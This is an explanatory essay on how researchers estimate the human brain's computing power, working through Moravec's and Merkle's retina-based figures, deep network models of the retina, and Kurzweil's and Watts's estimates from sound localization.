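# Estimates of the Human Brain's Computing Power from Vision, Hearing and Movement

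## What an estimate of the brain's computing power measures

Since the 1970s researchers have tried to estimate how fast a computer must be to do what a human brain does. The classic answer is 10^12 to 10^14 (1 trillion to 100 trillion) operations per second. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle gave that range for one of the methods in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued for the top of it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Both started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. They worked out how much computing power a robot vision program needs to do part of the retina's job, then multiplied by how much larger the brain is.

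Other methods give different estimates. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists published figures from 10^12 to 10^28. Much of that gap arises because people count different things and ask different questions, so a single figure means little until we know what it counts and which question it answers.

### The brain in a few numbers

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Its main signalling cells are neurons, which collect input from other cells. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre called the axon. The axon branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse usually releases a chemical that raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. The size of this effect changes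 with experience, which is one way the brain learns.

The usual modern count is 86 billion neurons, give or take 8 billion, with about as many cells of other kinds. It comes from Azevedo and colleagues (2009). Carlsmith (2020) cites it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Older estimates tend to use a round 100 billion, but the difference doesn't matter at this level of precision. Synapses are harder to count because they are tiny and decay soon after death. Most estimates put their number between 10^14 and 10^15, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

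The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, handles perception, language, planning and much else, but it holds only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement. The cerebellum makes up roughly a tenth of the brain's mass, so its share of the brain is much larger by neuron count than by mass.

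### Instructions and floating-point operations

Moravec's figures are in instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a computer program. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec gives the examples of adding two ten-digit numbers and storing the result in memory. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, so his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain is 10^14 instructions per second.

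Most recent work instead uses floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point number consists of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and a floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two such numbers. The unit became common because modern AI programs consist largely of these operations.

There is no fixed conversion rate between MIPS and FLOP/s. Many instructions only move data and do no arithmetic. An early machine might need several instructions for one floating-point multiplication, whereas one instruction on a modern graphics chip can carry out many. Among past computers, the ratio of FLOP/s to MIPS has varied by a factor of about a hundred. The precision of the numbers also matters. A standard floating-point number takes up 32 bits, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 would be enough to represent what happens at a synapse.

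In practice, people count one instruction as one floating-point operation. Moravec's retina figure rests on 100 million instructions for each image. *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?*, a retelling of the argument by the machine-learning group Princeton LIPS, changes these to 100 million floating-point operations and puts the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith makes the same substitution but labels it as an assumption. The substitution is tolerable for estimates that aim only at the right power of ten, though it could easily make them wrong by a factor of ten.

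Merkle thought that neither unit suited the brain and used three others. For the retina, Merkle counted "analog adds", each the summing of two continuous signals. For the whole brain, Merkle counted synapse operations and also the one-millimetre hops that a nerve impulse makes along an insulated axon. The synapse count came to 10^16 per second, at least a hundred times the retina-based figure. Merkle considered this difference reasonable because an analog add seems to do more work than a single synaptic event, so the brain should perform fewer of them. Two "operations per second" figures can therefore differ a hundredfold without contradicting each other if they count different operations.

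### Performing, matching and copying

People who ask about the brain's computing power may want to know how many operations the brain performs, how many a computer would need to match its abilities, or how many it would need to simulate its biology. These questions have different answers, but researchers often conflate them.

The number of operations the brain performs depends on what counts as an operation. Ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, so counting channel openings gives a much bigger number than counting spikes. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins and reached 10^21 calculations per second. None of these is wrong as a count, but Carlsmith argues that we can't infer what computer we would need from a count unless we also know how many FLOPs it takes to reproduce one of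 the counted events and have a reason to think that reproducing all of them would reproduce the brain's abilities.

A machine matches the brain, judged by inputs and outputs, if it can do the brain's tasks as well, such as reading a paper submitted to a scientific journal and writing a competent review within a week. The estimate is of how much computing power would be enough for this, given the right software. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might make one confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but it would not reveal the smallest number that could work, because a cleverer design might need far fewer. It would also be odd to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

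The estimate therefore gives a sufficient amount of computing power, but the minimum may be much lower. How much lower is unknown, although the AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are probably close to the most efficient possible. The estimate also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data to and from it, both of which a real machine would need in proportion to its computing power. A machine with enough computing power would still need the right software.

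Copying the biology usually takes the most computing power of the three, and the amount depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2008 estimates Carlsmith reviews, put it at 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that groups neurons into populations and at 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, opinion settled on levels of detail that require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. A working copy would also match the brain's performance, so a sound estimate for copying is an upper bound on the computing power needed to match it, though the bound can be very loose. For example, a V100, a graphics processor of the late 2010s, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, but simulating every transistor inside it would take far more than that.

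Matching what the brain does can take less computing power than simulating its neurons, as Moravec's arithmetic shows. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power at 10^14 instructions per second, or 1,000 for each of its 100 billion neurons. Moravec concedes that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. The figure is meant for efficient programs that reproduce what assemblies of a thousand or so neurons achieve together, without modelling each cell. Someone who objects that a neuron is far more complicated than the figure allows for is right, but must also show that the complication affects what the assembly does.

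### Two ways to get a number

A functional estimate starts from a job. Its general form is:

whole-brain figure = cost of the region's job × scaling ratio

The estimate is the computing power needed to run a program that does the same job as one region of the brain, multiplied by a scaling ratio, which is the size of the whole brain divided by the size of that region. Moravec estimated that the retina's job takes 1,000 MIPS and that the brain is 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

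Both inputs to the multiplication are hard to estimate, and an error in either changes the result by the same factor. The result is too high if the program is wasteful and too low if it does only part of what the region does. For example, a program that covers a tenth of the region's work gives an estimate for the whole brain that is ten times too low. The scaling ratio depends on whether one measures size by volume, mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. For the retina, Carlsmith finds that the ratio ranges from 1,000 to 1,000,000 depending on this choice. Scaling by any of these measures also assumes that a cubic millimetre (or a neuron, or a synapse) does about as much useful computing elsewhere in the brain as it does in the region studied.

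A structural estimate starts from parts. The commonest version is:

whole-brain figure = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

This method doesn't require knowing what each brain region does, which is an advantage because nobody knows that for most of the brain. Its weakness is the last factor, the number of operations per spike. The usual choice is one, on the reasoning that a spike adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage, but more elaborate models of the synapse or the neuron raise the number by several powers of ten. The method can also overestimate computing power. Carlsmith points out that applying it to computers, by counting low-level components such as transistors, gives far more computing power than the machines have. Computers are one of the few cases where anyone can check the method against a known answer.

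Carlsmith calls these the functional and mechanistic methods. Less common estimates start from the brain's energy supply or from how much information its parts exchange.

### Whether the unit makes sense for a brain

One objection to all these estimates is that measuring a brain in MIPS or FLOP/s looks like a category mistake, because a brain has no program counter, fetches no instructions from memory and contains no floating-point unit. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' survey supports this objection with a fairly strong comparison. An embedded processor from the early 2000s can perfectly imitate a Zilog Z80, a simple chip from the 1970s, while imitating a few large molecules and the few thousand small ones around them in real time takes a very powerful computer. The reader argues that this doesn't mean the molecules do more meaningful computing than the Z80.

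On the educational website Serendip Studio, a critic of Moravec objects that the brain is a parallel network, whereas Moravec counts the steps a serial computer would take. The critic guesses that the brain has 10^12 neurons, each handling a million instructions per second, and reports a total of 10^18 MIPS against Moravec's 10^8. The total should be 10^18 instructions per second, which is 10^12 MIPS. The guessed rate per neuron is also far too high, since recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. At ten spikes per second, 86 billion neurons would produce just under 10^12 spikes per second, about a hundredth of Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second. A count of neural events can be above or below 10^14, depending on which events one counts.

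The reply to both critics is that the figure describes the computer, not the brain. Moravec's chart of animals and machines rates each by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour, according to its caption. Carlsmith also states explicitly that the estimates do not depend on the brain doing anything like a floating-point operation. They depend on the assumption that a computer performing enough of these operations can do the same tasks as the brain. Some philosophers and scientists, including Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, have disputed that assumption, but that dispute is separate from the one about units.

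I would not say the reply disposes of everything. -->

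## Vision: what it takes to match the retina

The best-known functional estimates start with the retina because researchers understand it better than almost any other part of the brain. It takes in light, sends nerve impulses out along the optic nerve, and receives very little input from the rest of the brain. Researchers can remove a retina from an animal, keep it working in a dish, project any pattern onto it and record the response. Deeper in the brain, they often can't tell which features of a neuron's firing matter and which are accidental, as the neurobiologist Markus Meister describes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). The retina also suits these estimates because robot vision programs do similar work, and a programmer can count the instructions they use.

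### From light to nerve impulses

A human retina has about 100 million light receptors. Some 95 million are rods, which work in dim light, and 5 million are cones, which work in bright light. About 10 million other cells process the receptors' signals, and roughly a million ganglion cells send the results to the brain through their axons, which form the optic nerve. These round figures come from Stephen Baccus, a Stanford neurobiologist whose laboratory models the retina, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020). The retina can't send each receptor's signal separately because it has about a hundred receptors for every optic nerve fibre.

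Three classes of cell connect the receptors to the ganglion cells. Bipolar cells carry signals forward. Horizontal cells make sideways links among receptors and bipolar cells, and amacrine cells do the same among bipolar and ganglion cells. These sideways links let a ganglion cell respond to differences between neighbouring patches of the image. In the common "centre-surround" arrangement, which Meister describes in *The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025), light in the middle of a small patch excites the cell and light in the ring around it suppresses the cell. The two effects largely cancel under even light, but not when an edge crosses the patch, so the edge changes the cell's firing.

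A program gets a similar result by subtracting from each pixel the average brightness of the pixels around it. It can detect motion by comparing a patch of the image with the same patch a moment earlier. Moravec treated all of the retina's output as differences in brightness, either over space or over time.

### Moravec's first calculation

Moravec's first estimate, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), covered the whole human visual system. He was then at Stanford, writing vision programs on a PDP-10, the standard computer for AI research at the time. His estimate uses the concept of a simple operator, a small calculation repeated at every pixel, such as subtracting the local average.

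The optic nerve has a million fibres, so Moravec took the eye's image to have a million pixels. The eye handles about ten images a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operator, so Moravec supposed that it applies a thousand of them to each image, with successive layers producing more and more abstract descriptions. This gives:

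1,000 operators × 10 images per second = 10,000 million-pixel operators per second

The PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to apply one carefully hand-coded operator to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is 16 times as large, so it would take 160 seconds. Keeping up with the visual system would take 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, PDP-10s. Moravec then reduced this to 100,000, arguing that a general-purpose computer need not apply every operator to every part of every picture. He calls this reduction an order of magnitude, though it is a factor of 16.

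A PDP-10 executed about a million instructions per second, so processing 65,536 pixels in 10 seconds took about 150 instructions per pixel. A hundred thousand such machines would execute 10^11 instructions per second. The estimate of instructions per pixel came from experience with a real machine. The estimate of a thousand layers was much more speculative, because it assumed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, and nobody had a program that did what the deeper layers do.

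Moravec (1978) repeated the calculation in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* and explained how much the answer depends on the programming. The figure of 100,000 is for machines running hand-written machine code. Interpreted Lisp, which is easier to write but slower to run, would require 10 to 100 times as many. Someone who rewired the components of PDP-10s for this one task would need far fewer, "perhaps only one!" *Orientation-Selective VLSI Retina*, by Allen, Mead and colleagues, describes a dedicated circuit of this kind, a chip that computes the centre-surround response and the orientation of edges at every point of its light sensor.

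Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, was unconvinced. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he used the estimate to calculate the computer time needed to process a single picture. A thousand operators at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model of the PDP-10 would need only about nine hours. If speed were the only obstacle, somebody should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw as well as a person but more slowly. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power.

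This is a strong objection to the view that slow hardware alone held computer vision back, but it doesn't affect the estimate of how much hardware real-time vision would need once the right programs existed. Slow hardware also delays the search for those programs, as a passage in the 1978 version shows. Moravec's program for steering a vehicle around obstacles took several minutes per frame, and it often took tens of frames to tell whether a change had helped. Each test took hours, so he could not reasonably try ideas that made the program ten times slower.

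### A billion instructions per second

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation for a book, *Mind Children* (1988). According to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the new version started from the known functions of the retina and the cost of roughly equivalent steps in computer vision. It made no guess about the layers of the cortex, because the scaling ratio covered the rest of the brain. Moravec used the same retina figure in 1998:

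1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS for the retina, or 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell.

The million is the number of fibres in the optic nerve, each carrying one edge or motion signal, and it is the most certain of the three inputs. The 100 instructions come from robot vision. For example, averaging a block of 10 by 10 pixels takes about 100 additions, and one subtraction then gives an edge signal. A programmer can reduce this by reusing sums from neighbouring blocks, so 100 is not a minimum. Moravec's own figure rose to "a few hundred" instructions in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), which would put the retina at several thousand MIPS, though the essay gives only "over 1,000". Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's estimates of the computation needed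 for robot vision to be accurate.

The ten repetitions per second are easier to dispute. Moravec chose ten because people can't tell frames apart when they arrive faster than that. But as Carlsmith notes, Moravec also acknowledges in *Mind Children* that people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. The retina must therefore pass on some information about changes much faster than ten per second. If every detection had to run at 50 per second, the figure would be five times as high.

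Robots of the 1990s provide a rough check on Moravec's estimate that matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. By his account, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS to build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings from medium-resolution images. Robots did this last task, which in animals is done largely by the brain, with the computing power Moravec assigned to the retina alone. The comparison is loose because the robots used coarser images, but it doesn't suggest that 1,000 MIPS was too little for finding edges and motion.

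### Merkle's ten billion

Merkle did a very similar calculation in 1989 and got a figure ten times as high. He assumed that the ganglion cells perform centre-surround computations, or others of similar complexity. Each computation needs about 100 "analog adds" and happens about 100 times per second, so each ganglion cell performs about 10,000 adds per second. With a million axons in the optic nerve, the total is about 10^10 adds per second.

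| | Moravec, 1976–78 | Moravec, 1998 | Merkle, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the brain | Whole visual system | Retina | Retina |
| Parallel channels | 1 million pixels | 1 million ganglion cells | 1 million axons |
| Repetitions per second | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Work in each channel each time | 1,000 operators of about 150 instructions | 100 instructions | 100 analog adds |
| Total per second | 1.6 × 10^12 instructions, reduced to 10^11 | 10^9 instructions | 10^10 analog adds |

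The two retina figures differ only because they use different repetition rates. Merkle's rate is closer to current practice in neuroscience, where models of the retina commonly use time steps of 10 milliseconds, or 100 per second. Moravec's is closer to the rate at which people can tell successive pictures apart. Which rate is better depends on whether the machine has to reproduce the retina's signals or only support ordinary seeing.

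The units differ too. Converting Merkle's analog adds into instructions would raise the figure, perhaps by a factor of two or three, because a computer must also fetch the numbers and store the results.

Both calculations use 100 operations per detection, but the estimates came from the same small community of people who wrote vision programs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. Merkle took both the 100 adds and the 100 repetitions from a private communication from Tom Binford, a computer vision researcher whom Moravec had thanked in 1976. Merkle also cited *Mind Children* and thanked Moravec for comments.

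Carlsmith reports a third figure, from Rahul Sarpeshkar, who counted at least one multiplication, 12 times per second, for each of the retina's roughly one billion synapses. This gives at least 10^10 multiplications per second, the same as Merkle's total. However, Sarpeshkar gives little justification for these choices, and the synapse count is uncertain.

### What else the retina computes

Moravec and Merkle both assumed that the retina does little beyond detecting edges and motion. Biologists have since found many more functions. The retina contains about 100 types of neuron, including, by Meister's count, about 40 types of ganglion cell, each with its own circuit and kind of signal. E.J. Chichilnisky, who develops artificial retinas at Stanford, puts the number of ganglion cell types at about 20 in humans and perhaps 40 in mice in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J.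 Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020).

Some ganglion cells fire when an object moves differently from its background but stay silent when the whole scene shifts, as it does whenever the eye moves. Others respond more strongly to an approaching surface than to a receding one. Some fire near the leading edge of a moving object, which compensates for the delay in the receptors. Carlsmith adds that the retina can signal when an expected stimulus is absent, such as a missing flash in a regular series, and that it suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. It also adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day.

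None of this changes the number of channels, because the million fibres of the optic nerve already include those from every type of ganglion cell. It could change the amount of computation each channel needs. The size of that change depends on whether each new job needs a new program that takes a lot of computation.

Meister argues that most of them don't. In the standard model, a single scheme with different settings accounts for nearly the whole list:

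G = sum of w × N(K applied to S)

Here S is the pattern of light over space and time. K is a filter that represents one bipolar cell and takes a weighted sum of the light over a small patch and a short time. N is a rectifier, which passes positive values and blocks negative ones. The ganglion cell's response, G, is the sum of the results from many bipolar cells, each multiplied by its own weight w. Some versions include similar terms for amacrine cells.

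The rectifier lets the circuit detect changes that would otherwise cancel out. Suppose a ganglion cell receives input from the left and right halves of a patch, and some light moves from left to right while the total stays the same. The right-hand filter gives +1 and the left-hand filter gives −1. If the cell just added them, the sum would be zero and it would not respond. With a rectifier on each input, the −1 becomes 0, the sum is +1 and the cell fires. Biologists had seen cells in the cat retina behave this way by 1966. The same mechanism lets a cell respond to textures much finer than its patch.

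Going by Meister's argument, the extra jobs seem to need more filters of a familiar kind, combined in a second step. Baccus likewise thinks that a functional model of the retina could use one filter with a threshold for roughly every cell between the receptors and the output, or for every two or three of them. That would be about 10 million filters. If each needed as many operations as Merkle allowed for a centre-surround computation, the retina would need about 10^11 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. This estimate is rough, since a filter that covers time as well as space can easily take more than 100 additions.

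Adapting to changes in light probably adds little to the computation required. Meister told Open Philanthropy in 2019 that a model with three changing variables gets light adaptation about 80% right, and that ordinary forward processing would probably account for most of the computation.

However, evidence suggests that the simple scheme is too simple. Researchers developed much of it with spots, flashes and moving bars, and natural scenes have proved harder to model. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, finds that two stages of filtering often suffice for still pictures that flash on and off, but at least three seem necessary for natural scenes that change over time. The most successful models are now deep neural networks, which learn their filters from recordings.

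### Networks trained on recordings from real retinas

A deep network model of the retina takes a short film clip as input and predicts how strongly particular ganglion cells will fire. Its designers train it on recordings from cells in a real retina that was shown the same clip. Carlsmith calculated the computing power needed to run two such networks, and both results were far above Moravec's figure.

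Maheswaranathan and colleagues built one of these networks in 2019, using recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions correlated with the cells' responses at more than 0.7. A retina's responses to the same clip correlate at about 0.8 from one showing to the next, so the network was close to the best score one could expect.

Baccus, a co-author, gave Open Philanthropy the operation count. The input is a patch of 50 by 50 pixels over 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds each, or 0.4 seconds in total. Each unit in the first layer applies a filter that covers 15 by 15 pixels and all 40 steps, which takes 9,000 multiplications and about as many additions.

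| Layer | Units | Operations per unit | Operations per 10-millisecond step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,368 | 18,001 | 187 million |
| Second | 5,408 | 1,937 | 10.5 million |
| Output, for one ganglion cell | 1 | 10,816 | 10,816 |

Predicting a single ganglion cell takes a total of 197 million operations per step, or about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Moravec estimated a twentieth of that, 10^9 operations per second, for all one million ganglion cells.

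Most of this computation can be shared between cells, however. About 95% of the operations are in the first layer, and predicting another cell adds work only at the output. A network that predicts the 5 to 15 cells recorded in a typical experiment needs around 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. If the same network predicted 2,500 cells, one for each pixel of its input, it would need 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 per cell. Carlsmith multiplied this lower figure by a million ganglion cells to get 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina. The higher figure would give 2 × 10^15. The estimate thus changes two-hundredfold depending on how many cells are assumed to share a network, and Carlsmith had no firm basis for choosing that number.

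Batty and colleagues built the other network in 2017 from recordings of primate cells, which are a better guide to human vision. It is a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, and it captured about 80% of the explainable variation in firing. Each 0.83-millisecond step takes about 100,000 operations, so the network needs about 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumed that every ganglion cell would need its own copy, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina. That estimate may be too high, because the original network shared its layers among several cells.

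The salamander network needs about 10^4 times as much computation per ganglion cell as Moravec allowed, even when the total is divided among 2,500 cells. A factor of ten comes from running 100 times per second instead of Moravec's ten. The remaining factor of about 900 comes from the work per step, roughly 90,000 operations per cell compared with Moravec's 100.

Some of this work may be unnecessary. Each first-layer filter needs 18,000 operations because it can take any form over space and time. If a filter were instead a single spatial pattern that grew and faded over time, a program could apply the pattern once to each new frame, using 450 operations, and then combine the latest 40 results with another 80. Only an experiment could show whether the predictions would remain as good. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that adding some of the retina's own nonlinear mechanisms would probably make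 the networks simpler. Chichilnisky made a related point to Open Philanthropy by analogy, saying that a polynomial with many terms can approximate a cosine, but using the cosine itself is much simpler.

Scaled up to the whole brain, the networks give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, mostly above the 10^13 to 10^17 that Carlsmith got from counting neurons and synapses. Carlsmith concluded that they are weak evidence for higher estimates, partly because nobody had shown what such a model of a whole retina would look like. The networks' designers had also not shown that smaller ones would fail. Carlsmith also found it surprising that the tasks Moravec left out should multiply the computation needed by 10,000 or 100,000, especially when image classifiers handle larger, full-colour pictures with a similar amount of computation to the salamander network. Part of the gap may arise because predicting every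 cell's firing is harder than finding edges and motion.

The networks could also be too small. They work on small black-and-white images and don't include adaptation. Baccus's group had hardly tested dim light or sudden changes between bright and dim, and had not yet checked whether the network reproduced correlations between cells, which most researchers think matter. A high average score can hide an important failure, because missing a tiger in the bushes, in Baccus's example, may lower a model's score only slightly.

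Baccus thinks fairly small networks of the same type, scaled up to the whole retina, would probably be adequate, but Chichilnisky thinks the field is not that close to reproducing the retina's signals in every condition. Chichilnisky's laboratory has recorded about 500,000 ganglion cells and 50 billion spikes, and even this may not be enough data because there are so many possible images.

Newer work still doesn't show how large a model of the human retina would need to be under the full range of conditions. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025) uses a different kind of network, which learns how its internal state changes continuously over time. But it uses the salamander recordings from the study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, again in 10-millisecond steps, and concentrates on natural images.

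### Moravec's reply about hidden mechanisms

All these figures leave out the chemistry inside the cell, which some critics consider a fatal flaw. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange with readers, Paul Hughes objected that Moravec treated neurons as simple on/off switches. He argued that the estimate would have to rise at least a hundredfold if microtubules, tiny tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton, played a vital role in computing.

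Moravec replied that the comparison starts with the whole retina rather than with neurons. Anything microtubules contribute must show up in the retina's results, so a program that matches those results accounts for it. Moravec wrote that the approach includes every relevant mechanism "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

The logic is sound, and work on the retina supplies good examples. Receptors turn light into an electrical signal through a long chain of chemical reactions, but Baccus says a simple linear filter can replace the whole chain at any given average light level. One type of amacrine cell seems to compute motion separately in different branches. Meister says a modeller can handle this by giving each branch its own filter and rectifier, without simulating the branch itself.

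But Moravec's reply holds only if the program does everything the retina does, and his figure of 100 instructions is for a single edge or motion detection. The experiments on cats had already shown by 1998 that the retina does more than that. His reply therefore answers the objection that neurons are complicated inside, but leaves open the objection that the retina has outputs the program doesn't produce. The deep networks come closer to doing the whole job because they are built to reproduce the cells' actual firing, though only for the cells and images in the recordings.

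The most direct test would be to send a program's output into a blind person's optic nerve and find out what the person sees. Retinal implants can't yet do this, because their electrodes stimulate many fibres at once and surgeons can't tell beforehand which types of cell the electrodes will reach. Meister told Open Philanthropy that people in the field generally see the connection between electrodes and cells as the obstacle, and believe they could compute suitable signals if they could deliver them to the right fibres.

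The reply also covers only mechanisms in the retina. Researchers have looked there for sophisticated forms of learning, such as storing images, and have not found them. If neurons elsewhere in the brain learn through internal processes that take a lot of computation, a program that matches the retina perfectly could still leave out that computation.

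## Hearing: locating sounds

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil based a second functional estimate on hearing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he reports that a program needs about 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as a person does. He credits the figure to Lloyd Watts, an engineer who built software models of the auditory system. Kurzweil says the brain regions that locate sounds contain "at least 0.1 percent" of the brain's neurons, so he multiplies by 1,000 to get 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain, the same as Moravec's estimate.

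Like the retina's job, locating sounds is well enough understood for engineers to write programs that do it.

### How two ears find a direction

A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. It is also louder there, because the head blocks some of it on the way to the left ear. Human ears are about 20 centimetres apart and sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so the delay is never much more than 0.6 milliseconds. People can hear a source move about one degree from straight ahead, which changes the delay by only about 10 microseconds, roughly a hundredth of the time a single nerve impulse lasts.

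Different frequencies vibrate different places along a membrane in the cochlea, the coiled tube of the inner ear. Cells on the membrane turn the vibrations into nerve signals, which travel to the cochlear nucleus in the brainstem. These signals are sorted by frequency but don't directly record the sound's direction. The brain works out direction by comparing signals from the two ears, beginning at the next stage, a group of small nuclei called the superior olivary complex.

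The medial superior olive compares the times at which a sound reaches each ear (Fischl, Burger and colleagues, 2016, *Physiology and anatomy of neurons in the medial superior olive*). A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains this with the Jeffress model, in which each neuron in a row receives signals from both ears along fibres of different lengths and fires most when the signals arrive together. They arrive together only if the longer fibre delays the signal from the nearer ear by as much as the sound was delayed in reaching the other ear. The most active neuron therefore indicates the sound's direction. Kurzweil cites an experiment that found such neurons in chickens, each responding to a different delay. The evidence for such an orderly row is weaker in mammals.

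The lateral superior olive compares loudness between the two ears. Sound at the nearer ear excites its neurons and sound at the farther ear inhibits them, so their firing reflects the difference. According to *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*, a 2025 review, listeners can detect a difference of 1 decibel, which corresponds to about one degree in the sound's direction.

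Both nuclei send their output to the inferior colliculus in the midbrain. From there, signals pass through the thalamus to the auditory cortex. The brainstem extracts most of the information about direction, but damage to the cortex impairs people's ability to locate sounds, so the cortex must contribute too. It also has to combine cues across frequencies. To tell whether a sound is in front or behind, or above or below, listeners rely on how the outer ear alters the sound's mix of frequencies, because differences between the ears can't distinguish these directions.

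### Watts's model

Watts began studying the auditory pathway in 1989 at Caltech under Carver Mead, a co-designer of the retina chip that detects the orientation of edges. According to MIT Technology Review's *Clear Calls* (2008), the work led to a company, Audience, which sold a noise-cancelling chip for mobile phones.

Watts and his colleagues built the basic model between 1998 and 2002, working from the ear inward. Kurzweil describes it as reproducing what each region does to the signal, without simulating each neuron. The cochlea stage splits sound into frequency bands, reduces the difference between loud and quiet passages, and reproduces masking, in which one sound hides another. The cochlear nucleus stage detects features such as sudden onsets and edges and notches in the spectrum. Later stages compute time differences, as the medial superior olive does, and loudness differences, as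 the lateral superior olive does, and then apply the adjustments made in the inferior colliculus.

A patent application by Watts, published in 2003, describes one way to measure the time difference between the signals from two microphones. A program splits each signal into frequency channels, detects a feature in one channel of each signal, matches the two features and subtracts their times.

The commercial system uses these measurements to pick one voice out of a noisy scene. Watts (2007) explains in *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* that the system tags each component of the sound with its pitch, onset and, where there are two microphones, direction. It then groups components with similar tags, selects the wanted voice and turns it back into audio. Its cochlea stage updates with every audio sample, whereas the standard method of splitting sound into frequencies often updates only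 every 10 milliseconds. The system deliberately departs from biology by not using spikes and by reconstructing audio, which the brain doesn't need to do.

There is little evidence that the model hears as people do. Kurzweil (2006) claims that psychoacoustic tests, which measure what listeners can detect or tell apart, give "very similar results" on the simulation and on humans, but he gives no scores. Watts reports checking the components with the neuroscientists who had done the original research. Such checks against physiology could show that a component responds like the real nucleus without showing that the whole system locates a sound to within a degree. *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (Watts, 2008), a set of workshop slides, reports results with human listeners, but these are ratings of how good phone calls sounded with the noise suppression on and off, which support the product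 but don't measure localization.

Kurzweil was also an adviser to Audience, as the book discloses, and the 2008 slides use his projections of computing power, so the two men's figures should not count as independent.

### What localization costs to run

Kurzweil gives no arithmetic for the 10^11, but a rough calculation shows what the time comparison alone might need. Suppose a program divides the sound at each ear into 100 frequency bands and samples it 44,100 times per second, as a compact disc does. It tests 120 possible delays, which cover the range from −0.6 to +0.6 milliseconds in steps of 10 microseconds. Each test takes one multiplication and one addition per sample:

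100 bands × 120 delays × 2 operations × 44,100 samples per second ≈ 10^9 operations per second

Splitting the sound into bands adds perhaps 10% to this total. Using 3,000 bands, about one for each of the cochlea's main sensory cells, would raise the total to about 3 × 10^10. These assumptions are generous, because neighbouring bands carry much the same information and a program does not need to test every delay at every sample.

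The computers that ran Watts's models give another check. Watts (2012) recalls in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway* that by 2003 a single-core 1.4 GHz machine could run models of the cochlea and auditory brainstem in real time, one at a time, at close to biological resolution. Such a processor performs at most about four floating-point operations per clock cycle, or 6 × 10^9 per second, so each model needed less than that. Watts (2010) describes in *Real-time, high-resolution simulation of the auditory pathway* how the cochlea, the main cell types of the cochlear nucleus, both parts of the superior olive and a model of pitch perception all ran in real time on a notebook computer. A notebook of that year had a theoretical peak of a few times 10^10 operations per second, and most programs reach only a fraction of the peak.

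Judging by these machines, 10^11 is more than Watts's own localization stages used, probably 3 to 30 times as much. The extra could be a fair allowance for reaching human accuracy in echoing rooms and crowds. It could also reflect a broader task, since Kurzweil introduces the figure with "stream separation", telling apart the participants in a teleconference, which he says involves pitch and even language-specific cues as well as position.

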